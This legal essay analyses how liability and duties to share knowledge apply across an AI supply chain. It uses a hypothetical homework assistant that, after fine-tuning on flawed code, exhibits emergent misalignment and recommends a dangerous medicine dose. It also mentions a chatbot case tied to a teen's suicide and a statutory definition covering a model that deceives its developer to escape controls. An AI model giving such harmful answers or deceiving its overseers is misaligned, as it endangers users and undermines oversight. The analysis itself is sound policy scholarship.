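The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* in June 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government identify and persecute them for their religious beliefs. Justice Amy Coney Barrett held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover those who aid torture, because it does not mention aiding and abetting. She also held that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law about breaches of international law. A claimant therefore has to check whether a federal statute covers helpers before arguing about what the helper knew.

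These rulings weaken the case for pooling knowledge to prove a serious wrong. The gun makers and Cox allegedly knew what their customers were doing, and the court still found that knowledge was not enough. It would be odd to treat a developer more harshly for facts it never knew. Aiding and abetting also requires someone to have committed the main wrong, and in the school assistant case perhaps nobody did.

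The rulings do not change the law of negligence. A developer that hears of dangerous doses and keeps running the assistant may not be helping anyone commit a wrong, but a jury could still find it negligent.

### Google and Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and hired them back.

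In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Mukherjee and Chang emphasise that she considered how the app worked, including its lack of age checks, instead of what the chatbot had said.

Conway let Garcia pursue Google on two grounds. Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google could also be liable for aiding and abetting, because Garcia alleged that it knew from its own work on chatbots that such a product was dangerous, and that it had supplied the computing services on which the app ran.

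In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but they did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether Google had known anything, and the ruling is only one trial judge's view of Garcia's allegations.

Neither claim against Google needed pooled knowledge. Garcia said that Google itself knew of the danger, and that the founders had taken their knowledge with them to the new company. When the same person works for two companies, ordinary imputation can attribute what he knows to both. Australia's High Court similarly held that Captain Cook College's parent company was also liable through the involvement of Blake Wills, an officer of the parent who was running the college. The school assistant's three companies have no such person in common.

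### Common enterprise

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sometimes sues a group of linked companies as a common enterprise. It has to show that they operate as one business, for example because they share owners, offices, staff and bank accounts. A court can then hold each company liable for what the others did. Three independent companies in an AI supply chain would not qualify.

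*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes a much broader version, which would treat the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer of a diagnostic AI system as one enterprise when the system injures a patient. Doctors and hospitals have different legal duties, and a patient may be unable to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault.

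A lawsuit over a surgical robot, mentioned in the article, illustrates the problem. The trial judge refused to hear a doctor experienced in robotic surgery because the doctor did not know enough about that robot's technical workings.

The proposal combines common enterprise with strict liability, so the patient would not have to prove what anyone knew. Under it, the injured student could claim against all three companies without working out which of their decisions had caused the dangerous answer. But the proposal pools the companies' responsibility for paying, not their knowledge, so it would not help a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge.

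### Systems that include other companies

Bant argues that a company's state of mind lies in the systems it operates, and that such a system can include other companies. In the Empower case, outside individuals and firms signed up students and subcontracted work to dozens of others.

The Bant article also describes a case against the Australian Institute of Professional Education, which contracted with 35 recruitment firms. Those firms used an unknown number of subcontractors, only some of which the institute had approved. The institute paid commission for students who stayed enrolled until their fees were due, and dropped firms that brought in too few students. It did not train recruiters in consumer law. Enrolments rose sharply, but the number of staff serving students did not change, and complaints that reached the chief executive led to no significant reform.

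Justice Bromwich held that the recruiters' conduct was relevant to the institute's system even if some of it was not legally the institute's own. The institute's contracts, large commissions and lack of checks had encouraged what the recruiters did.

Bant concludes from such cases that the central company needs only as much control over the other company as that company's role requires. It need not own shares in the other company, and a contract clause denying agency does not settle the matter. The other company can also run an independent business, provided it was acting as part of the central company's system on the occasion in question.

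She would apply the same approach to corporate groups, where courts have been more cautious. In *James Hardie & Co Pty Ltd v Hall* (1998), a man contracted asbestosis at a factory in New Zealand. Two Australian companies in the same group regularly gave directions and recommendations to the board of the subsidiary that employed him. The trial judge held that the two companies owed him a duty of care, but the appeal judges disagreed. They thought the trial judge's reasoning was hard to distinguish from relying on the holding company's 95% stake in the subsidiary.

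Bant agrees that owning shares proves little. She would ask whether working conditions at the factory were part of the Australian companies' own system. If they were, those companies knew the conditions and the risks, even if another company employed the workers.

This argument works well against the company that turned its departments into subsidiaries. The parent still designs the whole business, so it knows that it has set up no way for a safety finding to get from the research subsidiary to the people who build assistants. A court could find the parent reckless if it had also had some warning.

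The theory fits three independent companies less well. The recruiters brought students to the college, and the college paid them for it. A fine-tuner builds its own product and pays the developer. The developer's control over it is more like a landlord's over a tenant. The theory would fit better if the developer ran a partner programme that paid fine-tuners for every school they signed up, dropped those that were slow to sign schools up, and left out safety tests. Even then, a court would not be combining what each company knew. In the Empower case, the judge found "callous indifference" to consumer protection, which Bant regards as probably a form of recklessness.

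Bant also reports that the legal scholar Fiona McGaughey has extended the theory to modern slavery. Suppose a retailer sells very cheap clothes from a country known in the industry for forced labour. The retailer can see from its own business model that the risk is high, so failing to investigate is a choice and not just an oversight.

A deployer that always bought the cheapest assistant and never asked about its testing would be in a similar position, but only if the danger were equally well known in its trade. A firm that runs software for schools may never have heard of emergent misalignment.

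### A graph for dividing blame

Mukherjee, of the firm Avyayam Holdings, and Chang, a marketing professor at Singapore Management University, propose that courts draw a graph whose nodes are the people, companies and AI systems involved in the harm. Arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence, such as a user's instruction or a developer's design choice, and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. An AI system cannot be liable, so a court would use its node only to trace the system's behaviour back to people and companies.

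A court would set the weights by examining three features of the AI system. The goal its developers gave it is evidence of their purpose, the risks it could predict are evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

In their invented example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and it launches other programs that copy protected material on a huge scale. The developer's arrow is heavy because the developer had rewarded speed above legal compliance, the system's own logs contained warnings of infringement, and the only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, and heavy if the user told the program to get round a competitor's access restrictions.

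A graph of the school assistant case would have arrows from the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer to the assistant. The fine-tuner's arrow would probably be the heaviest, because it chose the flawed code and tested the assistant only on homework and programming. The developer's arrow might be moderate if it hosted the training and light if it had only published the weights. The weight of the deployer's arrow would depend on whether a careful firm would have tested the assistant on some health questions first.

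This would help a jury compare the companies and divide the compensation among them. But each company's weight depends on what it knew or should have known, so the graph records separate findings of fault and does not combine the companies' knowledge. The labels are also a matter of judgement, as Mukherjee and Chang accept, so two juries could draw the same graph and weigh it differently.

They also attribute too much foresight to developers. They argue that a developer who trains a model on text describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. Since large models learn from much of the internet, a developer would then count as knowing almost every published risk, including emergent misalignment.

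Mukherjee and Chang's use of the Cruise robotaxi accident relies on hindsight. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise software misclassified the collision, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang call the company's knowledge of this fault "undeniable", partly because its later investigation and recall confirmed it. But the investigation and recall came after the accident, so they don't establish that Cruise could have known about the fault beforehand.

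### Objections to pooling between companies

When a court pools knowledge inside a company, the knowledge belongs to the company that will pay the fine. A supply chain is not a legal person, so the court would have to choose which company in it receives the others' knowledge. In English law, *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897) established that a company is legally separate even from a man who owns almost all its shares, and suppliers and customers are less closely connected than that.

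Bant replies that holding a parent company responsible for its own system does not deny that its subsidiaries are separate. This reply is convincing where one company controls the others, but the objection succeeds for independent companies. To blame one of them, a court needs evidence of what that company itself knew, did or neglected.

A company may also have no right to see another's data. The fine-tuner cannot demand the developer's unpublished research, and a developer that hosts customers' files may have promised not to look at them. A company should not be treated as knowing what it was not allowed to find out. But either company could test the finished assistant without access to anyone's data.

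A developer's promise not to look at a customer's data is also less of an excuse if the developer wanted the promise for its own protection. Many customers, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on medical records, have good reasons to insist on one. A court would need to find out whom the promise was meant to protect, much as it would need to know why the pipeline company's lawyers and field workers never spoke.

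Confidentiality can prevent companies from sharing what they know even when they want to. The deployer's logs contain students' questions about their health, and the developer's findings may be commercially valuable. Companies may also worry about competition law, because regulators may treat exchanges of sensitive information between competitors as evidence of collusion. A developer can compete with its own customer, for example if it also sells a study assistant.

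These are good reasons not to hand over the logs or the research, but much weaker reasons to give no warning, because a useful warning can be very short and need not disclose a price or a business plan. The deployer could tell the fine-tuner that students ask about medicines, without identifying any of the students, and the developer could tell its customers to test any model they have trained on flawed code.

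Pooling knowledge would be especially harsh on developers that publish their models' weights. Thousands of strangers may train copies of a model, and the developer cannot find out what they know or withdraw the copies. If it had to answer for their knowledge, its safest choice would be not to publish weights. That would harm research on emergent misalignment, since most of the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested for it had published weights.

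There is no good way to pool the companies' knowledge when a developer publishes its model's weights, so a court should judge that developer by what it knew and could have tested when it released the model. The court could reasonably expect the developer to run the known tests once and publish the results with the weights.

Pooling knowledge could also punish the company that did the research. In the school assistant case, the developer's finding makes the other two facts alarming. If the developer had never studied the problem, the pooled facts would not reveal the danger, and a careless competitor with no research department would be safer in court. OpenAI's researchers helped explain emergent misalignment by experimenting on the company's own model, and a rule that turned such work into evidence of guilt would discourage it.

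The law should distinguish between findings that a company publishes and findings that it keeps to itself. Once a developer has published a warning and told its customers, they know about the problem too, and the developer has done much of what anyone could ask of it. A developer that finds its model unusually susceptible and says nothing deserves less protection. Courts would also have to find companies negligent for skipping tests that their competitors routinely run, or companies would still have a financial reason not to test.

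### Four versions of the school assistant

Pooling knowledge is easiest to defend when the three companies are subsidiaries whose parent decides what they tell one another. A court could combine what the subsidiaries knew when judging the parent, as it could if they were departments of one company. It would be less fair to treat each subsidiary as knowing what the others knew, because it may have had no power to ask them for it.

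If the developer and the fine-tuner are partners in building the assistant, their two facts can be pooled. The deployer's fact can be added only if the deployer is also a partner or acts as the partnership's agent.

If the companies are independent and the developer hosts the fine-tuning, a court can pool only facts that the developer itself collected. For example, if the developer's software scans every customer's data and marks the fine-tuner's programs as insecure, the developer has both that result and its own research, and a court can combine them as it would facts from two departments of one company. If nobody has scanned the data, the developer merely stores it, and the better claim is that it carelessly failed to test a model it had trained.

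If the fine-tuner downloaded the weights from a developer that has never heard of it, their knowledge cannot be pooled. The student's best claims are that the fine-tuner and the deployer each released an assistant without checking what it told people about medicines. The developer would be at fault only for its own choices at release, such as keeping quiet about a test its model had failed.

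## Which laws require AI companies to share what they know?

Ordinary injury law rarely requires a company to find out what its suppliers and customers know, which is a large part of why courts cannot fairly pool knowledge across independent companies. A statute can create such a duty. If the law makes a developer warn its customers about a fault, someone at the customer has read the warning, and ordinary imputation makes that person's knowledge the company's. A court then doesn't have to treat the customer as knowing something that nobody there knew.

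Suppose the developer in the school assistant case had to tell its customers that training on flawed code can make its model give harmful answers. An engineer at the fine-tuner who read this notice and knew the training data contained flawed programs would have two of the three facts. If he released the assistant without testing it, a jury could well find him reckless. If nobody at the fine-tuner opened the notice, the company would have ignored a warning addressed to it, which is at least careless. If the developer never sent the notice, it would have broken the law, regardless of what the fine-tuner should have guessed.

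A duty to ask has a similar effect. If the law required the fine-tuner to ask the deployer what students use the assistant for, a fine-tuner that never asked could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told it. It still would not know the answer, so it would usually be only negligent. But a manager who did not ask because he feared the answer might be wilfully blind.

These duties can only spread information that somebody already has. They also encourage companies to protect themselves by listing every published hazard, and an engineer learns little from a warning deep in a long list. Their usefulness therefore depends largely on what the law requires the notice to include and who receives it.

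### What developers must tell their customers in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model", and the company that puts a model or system on the market is its "provider". In the school assistant case, the developer would be the provider of the model, and the fine-tuner would be the provider of the AI system built on it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the main rule. A developer must supply documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, although the developer may protect trade secrets. The developer must also publish a summary of the content it trained the model on, and give fuller technical documents to the AI Office, the Commission's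 AI regulator, on request.

A known tendency to become misaligned after training on bad examples is surely a limitation in the ordinary sense. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the documentation as covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements, and training and test data, none of which concerns how the model behaves after a customer trains it further. A developer could argue that the customer's data caused the fault and that the model itself has no such limitation.

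Article 53 does not require developers to give deployers any information. It also does not require them to give any to a fine-tuner that downloads a model released under a free and open licence with its weights and architecture published, unless the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission reasons that open models support research and are already transparent. But published weights do not reveal the results of a developer's private tests, and developers have the least contact with the people using their models when they release them this way.

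These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that build on a model can report its developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. The channel therefore suits a fine-tuner that asked for documents and didn't get them, but it is little use when the developer has hidden a fault that the fine-tuner doesn't know about.

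### When a fine-tuner counts as a provider

A fine-tuner must document its own changes to a model only if it counts as the provider of the changed model. The Act does not define when that happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

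Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data, so for any one model the comparison depends on the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained its model on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read. A fine-tuner would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o misaligned, at a high estimate of 500 tokens each, total 3 million tokens, about a millionth of the threshold.

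If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, it uses a third of a fixed figure instead. That figure is 10²⁵ operations (the arithmetic steps of training) for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. The Commission accepts that few companies may meet the test now and calls it mainly forward-looking. Companies that do meet it usually have duties only for their own changes and new training data. But a company that meets the test with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

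When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it can be unclear which of them changed the model. The Commission would decide this case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A developer that hosts the training keeps that control, so its duty to keep its documentation current might extend to the customer's version. The duty would then fall on the company that can access both the research and the customer's data.

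The Commission formally enacted the guidelines in November 2025, according to the Italian legal site BioDiritto, but they do not bind courts. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the Commission's test measures the wrong thing, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. A threshold based on the amount of computing or dataset size would miss the school assistant.

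### Stronger duties for high-risk systems

The Act's strongest rules on sharing information cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, which include some used in education, recruitment and credit scoring. A study assistant that marks students' work is probably high-risk, because the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but one that only helps with homework probably isn't.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. A school company that began using the homework assistant to mark exams would also become a provider, perhaps without realising it.

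The company that first sold the system must then help the new provider. Under the wording in force since 27 July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must provide technical documentation and access for testing, and tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the warning that the school assistant's makers needed. But the duty does not apply if the original seller has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do in its standard terms.

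A separate paragraph of Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of parts, including foundation models, to agree in writing what information, access and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers that release components under open licences are exempt, unless the component is a foundation model.

The Act leaves the content of these agreements largely open. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to supply high-risk systems, including useful medical ones. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, have an interest in light duties and contributed support or comments to the project. The danger is still plausible because a supplier may earn little from any one high-risk customer.

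Schnurr also describes a gap that affects the many companies that rent and fine-tune models through a cloud service hosting several developers' models. These companies have a contract with the cloud service but may have none with the developer, so the only supplier they can question may not know about the fault. AI agents that rely on outside websites make the problem worse, because a website's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

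The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, identified in COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* as Regulation 2026/1744. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 24 July as the law's publication date and 27 July as the date it took effect. The National Law Review gives the new dates for the rules as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices.

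### Incidents involving the largest models

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.

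The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so the student's injury would qualify if the assistant ran on such a model and the developer heard about it. But the developer reports to regulators, and Article 55 does not require it to warn other companies that have fine-tuned the same model. A second fine-tuner with similar data would depend on the AI Office or the developer's goodwill to learn what had happened.

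### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on advanced AI focus on the largest developers and on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions. Fine-tuners and deployers can read these documents, but the law gives them no right to ask for more.

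Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. Other companies will see only anonymised annual summaries.

The student's injury would probably not count as a critical safety incident. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition of a critical incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that this definition leaves out whoever prompted, deployed or configured the model. The criticism is fair as it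 applies to the supply chain, because an inquiry limited to the model and its developer can easily miss what a fine-tuner did to the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). As in California, the reports go to the state.

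Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal research might find a result about fine-tuning that the developer had never published. Whether customers would hear of it depends on what the auditor examines and who may read the audit results.

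### Where the three facts would go

If all three companies in the school assistant case operated in the EU, the law would require them to share what they know as follows. The last column assumes that the state laws apply to a large American developer.

| Fact | EU, if the assistant only helps with homework | EU, if it also marks work (from December 2027) | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
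| Training on flawed code can make the model harmful | To the fine-tuner, if this counts as a limitation; to nobody, if the model has an open licence and no systemic risk | To the fine-tuner, if the written agreement covers it | To anyone, if the developer chooses to publish it |
| The training data contain flawed code | To nobody | To the deployer, if the fine-tuner sees a risk worth mentioning in its instructions | To nobody |
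| Students ask about their health | To nobody | To the fine-tuner, if the deployer sees a risk | To nobody |

One company, the fine-tuner, would have a real chance of holding all three facts only if the assistant were high-risk. Even then, each company has to recognise that its fact matters before passing it on, and in this case neither the deployer nor the fine-tuner would. A duty to report risks therefore works badly where each fact looks harmless by itself.

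A more specific duty would work better. The trucking regulations told companies which records to collect, so they had to file a log whether or not anyone suspected it was false. An AI law could require every fine-tuner to tell the developer what kind of data it used, and every deployer to tell the fine-tuner which subjects users raise. Neither company would have to judge whether the information was a sign of danger.

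### From the deployer back to the developer

Most of these laws require developers to pass information towards users. Developers also need information to come back to them, because they can retest their models and warn every customer at once.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to monitor how the system works and tell its provider if they have reason to think it is dangerous. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider must then normally report the incident to a national authority within 15 days. In the school assistant case, the provider is the fine-tuner, and the Act does not generally require it to pass this information on to the developer. The written agreement under Article 25 exists to help the fine-tuner comply, not to inform the developer.

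The deployer of an assistant that only helps with homework does not even have a duty to tell the fine-tuner. A developer could therefore supply a model to a hundred fine-tuners and never learn of the dangerous answers that several of them had heard about.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes voluntary guidance to address this gap. Fine-tuners would choose only developers that accept incident reports, and would promptly report any incident involving a modified model. Developers would tell fine-tuners if a modification seemed to have increased risk. Voluntary guidance is a weak answer here, because a fine-tuner that reports a dangerous dose also creates evidence against itself. The law could make fine-tuners less reluctant to report by limiting how claimants use the reports in court, though injured people would lose some evidence.

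Williams and colleagues also describe an approach from food law that would not require companies to admit fault. Under EU rules, a food business must be able to identify who supplied a product and who bought it, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. If each company in an AI supply chain recorded which model it started from and what it changed, a regulator investigating the student's injury could find the developer, and then the other assistants built on the same model. Tracing forward from the developer would still fail if the model's weights were published.

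### Proposals for regulating fine-tuners

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies business operations, propose keeping the Commission's computing threshold and adding a "consequence scan". The fine-tuner would identify who could be harmed if its changes went wrong, using an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. If it found a major risk, it would count as a provider however little computing it had used. Companies making substantial changes would have to evaluate the risks before release, while others would only have to analyse and document them.

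The scan takes little effort, but it can find only harms that the people doing it can imagine. The school assistant's engineers would list only insecure programs. Hacker and Holweg's other main proposal, comparative testing, is better suited to finding unexpected harms. A company runs the same tests on the original model and the fine-tuned one and examines any differences. This would reveal the fault if the tests included questions outside the fine-tuner's trade. To make comparison easier, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies of their models.

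Hacker and Holweg would also use the comparison to decide who is responsible. If the original model behaves well and the modified one does not, they generally blame the company that modified it. In emergent misalignment, the comparison would always point to the fine-tuner, because the foundation model behaves well until someone trains it on bad examples. They make an exception for a developer that failed to warn about known limitations, and in the school assistant case responsibility would depend entirely on that exception.

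Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expect that the law will have to make developers consider how customers might modify their models. They would impose duties on fine-tuners later, and only if harm persists, partly because there are so many fine-tuners. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others, and Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

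If direct rules did become necessary, this proposal would apply them only to companies that had modified an already regulated model and had either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had some other reason to believe the change could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer. Those companies would then have to register with a regulator and show that their versions are safe enough.

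Under this proposal, the school assistant's fine-tuner would have no duties unless the developer had warned it. It is sensible to hold a company responsible for risks it has been told about, but this rule would also give fine-tuners a reason to prefer developers that don't warn them. The law could prevent this by requiring every developer to run the published tests for emergent misalignment and report the results to its customers.

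The main reason for caution is the effect on small fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues point out that compliance costs are hardest on start-ups, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. Strict duties on developers can also hurt small fine-tuners, because a developer that must answer for every modification may forbid fine-tuning or store customers' conversations for long periods to check them. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use a simple scan, templates and codes of conduct.

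The burden depends on which duty the law imposes. A small fine-tuner would need an afternoon to read a one-page warning and state what data it used, and little longer to ask the finished model 50 questions outside its specialty. Searching the model's answers for a rare dangerous dose costs far more, and a three-person company may be unable to afford it. A developer or a large deployer could pay for that search and share the result with every small firm using the same model.

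## Which liability rules need no proof of knowledge?

A three-person fine-tuning company could share all the information the law required and still release an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose once in a thousand answers. A student who took that dose would need money for treatment, and several liability rules could let the student recover it without proving what anyone knew. These rules differ in what the student has to prove instead, and in who pays if one of the companies has gone bankrupt.

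### Negligence

The student could sue all three companies for negligence, and a company could not defend itself by showing that nobody there knew of the risk. The developer gave its customers no warning about flawed code, the fine-tuner tested the assistant only on homework and programming, and the deployer never tried a question about medicines.

Each company would reply that it could not have foreseen bad code leading to bad medical advice. The strength of that reply depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for a broad description because AI companies know that alignment failures happen and sell their products anyway, even though nobody can easily predict a particular failure. A broad description is fair to a developer that has studied the problem. For a small fine-tuner it comes close to strict liability, because almost any harm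 is foreseeable if the risk is that AI may misbehave.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, doubts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer could use unpredictability as an excuse. He found no lawsuit in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a model whose dangers it could not reduce would invite punitive damages.

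Causation is harder to prove. The student must show that the fine-tuner's carelessness, and not just its product, led to the injury. If the assistant gave a dangerous dose in one of every thousand answers about painkillers, a test of 50 such answers would have had only a 5% chance of finding one. The fine-tuner could then argue that a reasonable test would not have prevented the injury. That argument fails if the fault was common enough for a short test to find.

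Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation once a claimant has strong evidence of carelessness. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, writing that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A student could use this rule against a fine-tuner that skipped health questions, because skipping them made a dangerous answer more likely to reach a user.

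### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

The student may also struggle to show what a company did wrong, because the evidence is technical and few independent experts can explain it. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies, and their organisations need the companies' permission to examine new models.

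He therefore proposes that courts adopt a malfunction rule. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. Many states already have such a rule for defective products. Negligence law has a similar, older doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which covers accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless.

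Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The school assistant fits this definition badly, since a human tutor who gave the wrong dose by mistake would be careless but not a criminal. Under the second, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety. The assistant fits this one well, because anyone would expect a homework tool not to recommend a dangerous dose.

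The proposal is less useful in a supply chain, because a malfunction suggests that somebody was careless but doesn't show who. The student would need more evidence to link the fault to a particular company, such as the comparison between original and modified models that Hacker and Holweg recommend.

### Defective products in American law

Under American product law, a maker is strictly liable for harm caused by a product that departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. If the design itself is the problem, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claim about a missing warning concerns risks that the maker knew about or should have foreseen. Design and warning claims are therefore close to negligence, though neither requires proof that anyone actually knew of the risk.

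The student could make a good design claim against the fine-tuner, which could have removed the flawed programs or retrained the model briefly on sound code. The claim against the developer would be for failure to warn.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts should classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring strict liability. Flawed code in the training data is a little like a germ in the dairy's milk, though the dairy never meant to sell germs. The fine-tuner's engineers chose their data and knew about the flaws, so a court could reasonably call using it a design decision.

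Courts have also not settled whether an AI system is a product, although Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

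A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to learn after release. According to one of the directive's recitals, the explanations that precede its rules, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

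The defendants might still argue that a wrong dose is only information. The recitals say that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The student would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the dose. This seems the better view, since according to the recitals software can cause damage by running, but courts have not yet decided the question.

| Company | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
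|---|---|---|
| Developer | It made a component, the foundation model | The model was not defective, or became so only after leaving its control |
| Fine-tuner | It made the assistant | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Deployer | It sold the assistant under its own name, or could not name a supplier within a month of being asked | It was only a distributor |

The developer's defence depends on who ran the fine-tuning. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if it can still update the product or if it authorises someone else's modification. A developer that hosts the training meets both conditions, so it cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose later. It could still argue that the defect came from the assistant's design rather than from the developer's model.

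A developer that publishes its weights is less exposed to liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

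The student must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the student shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the student only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

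Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, whatever the company itself knew. In effect, this treats every manufacturer as knowing what the whole field has published, which goes well beyond anything American judges have done in pooling employees' knowledge. Since Betley and colleagues published their findings in February 2025, a fine-tuner could hardly argue that this kind of fault was undiscoverable. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

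The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help Workday's rejected applicants or a customer whom a chatbot had misled about a price.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* mentions. Negligence claims, including those against a deployer that is only a distributor, therefore still fall under each country's own law.

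### California's ban on blaming the AI

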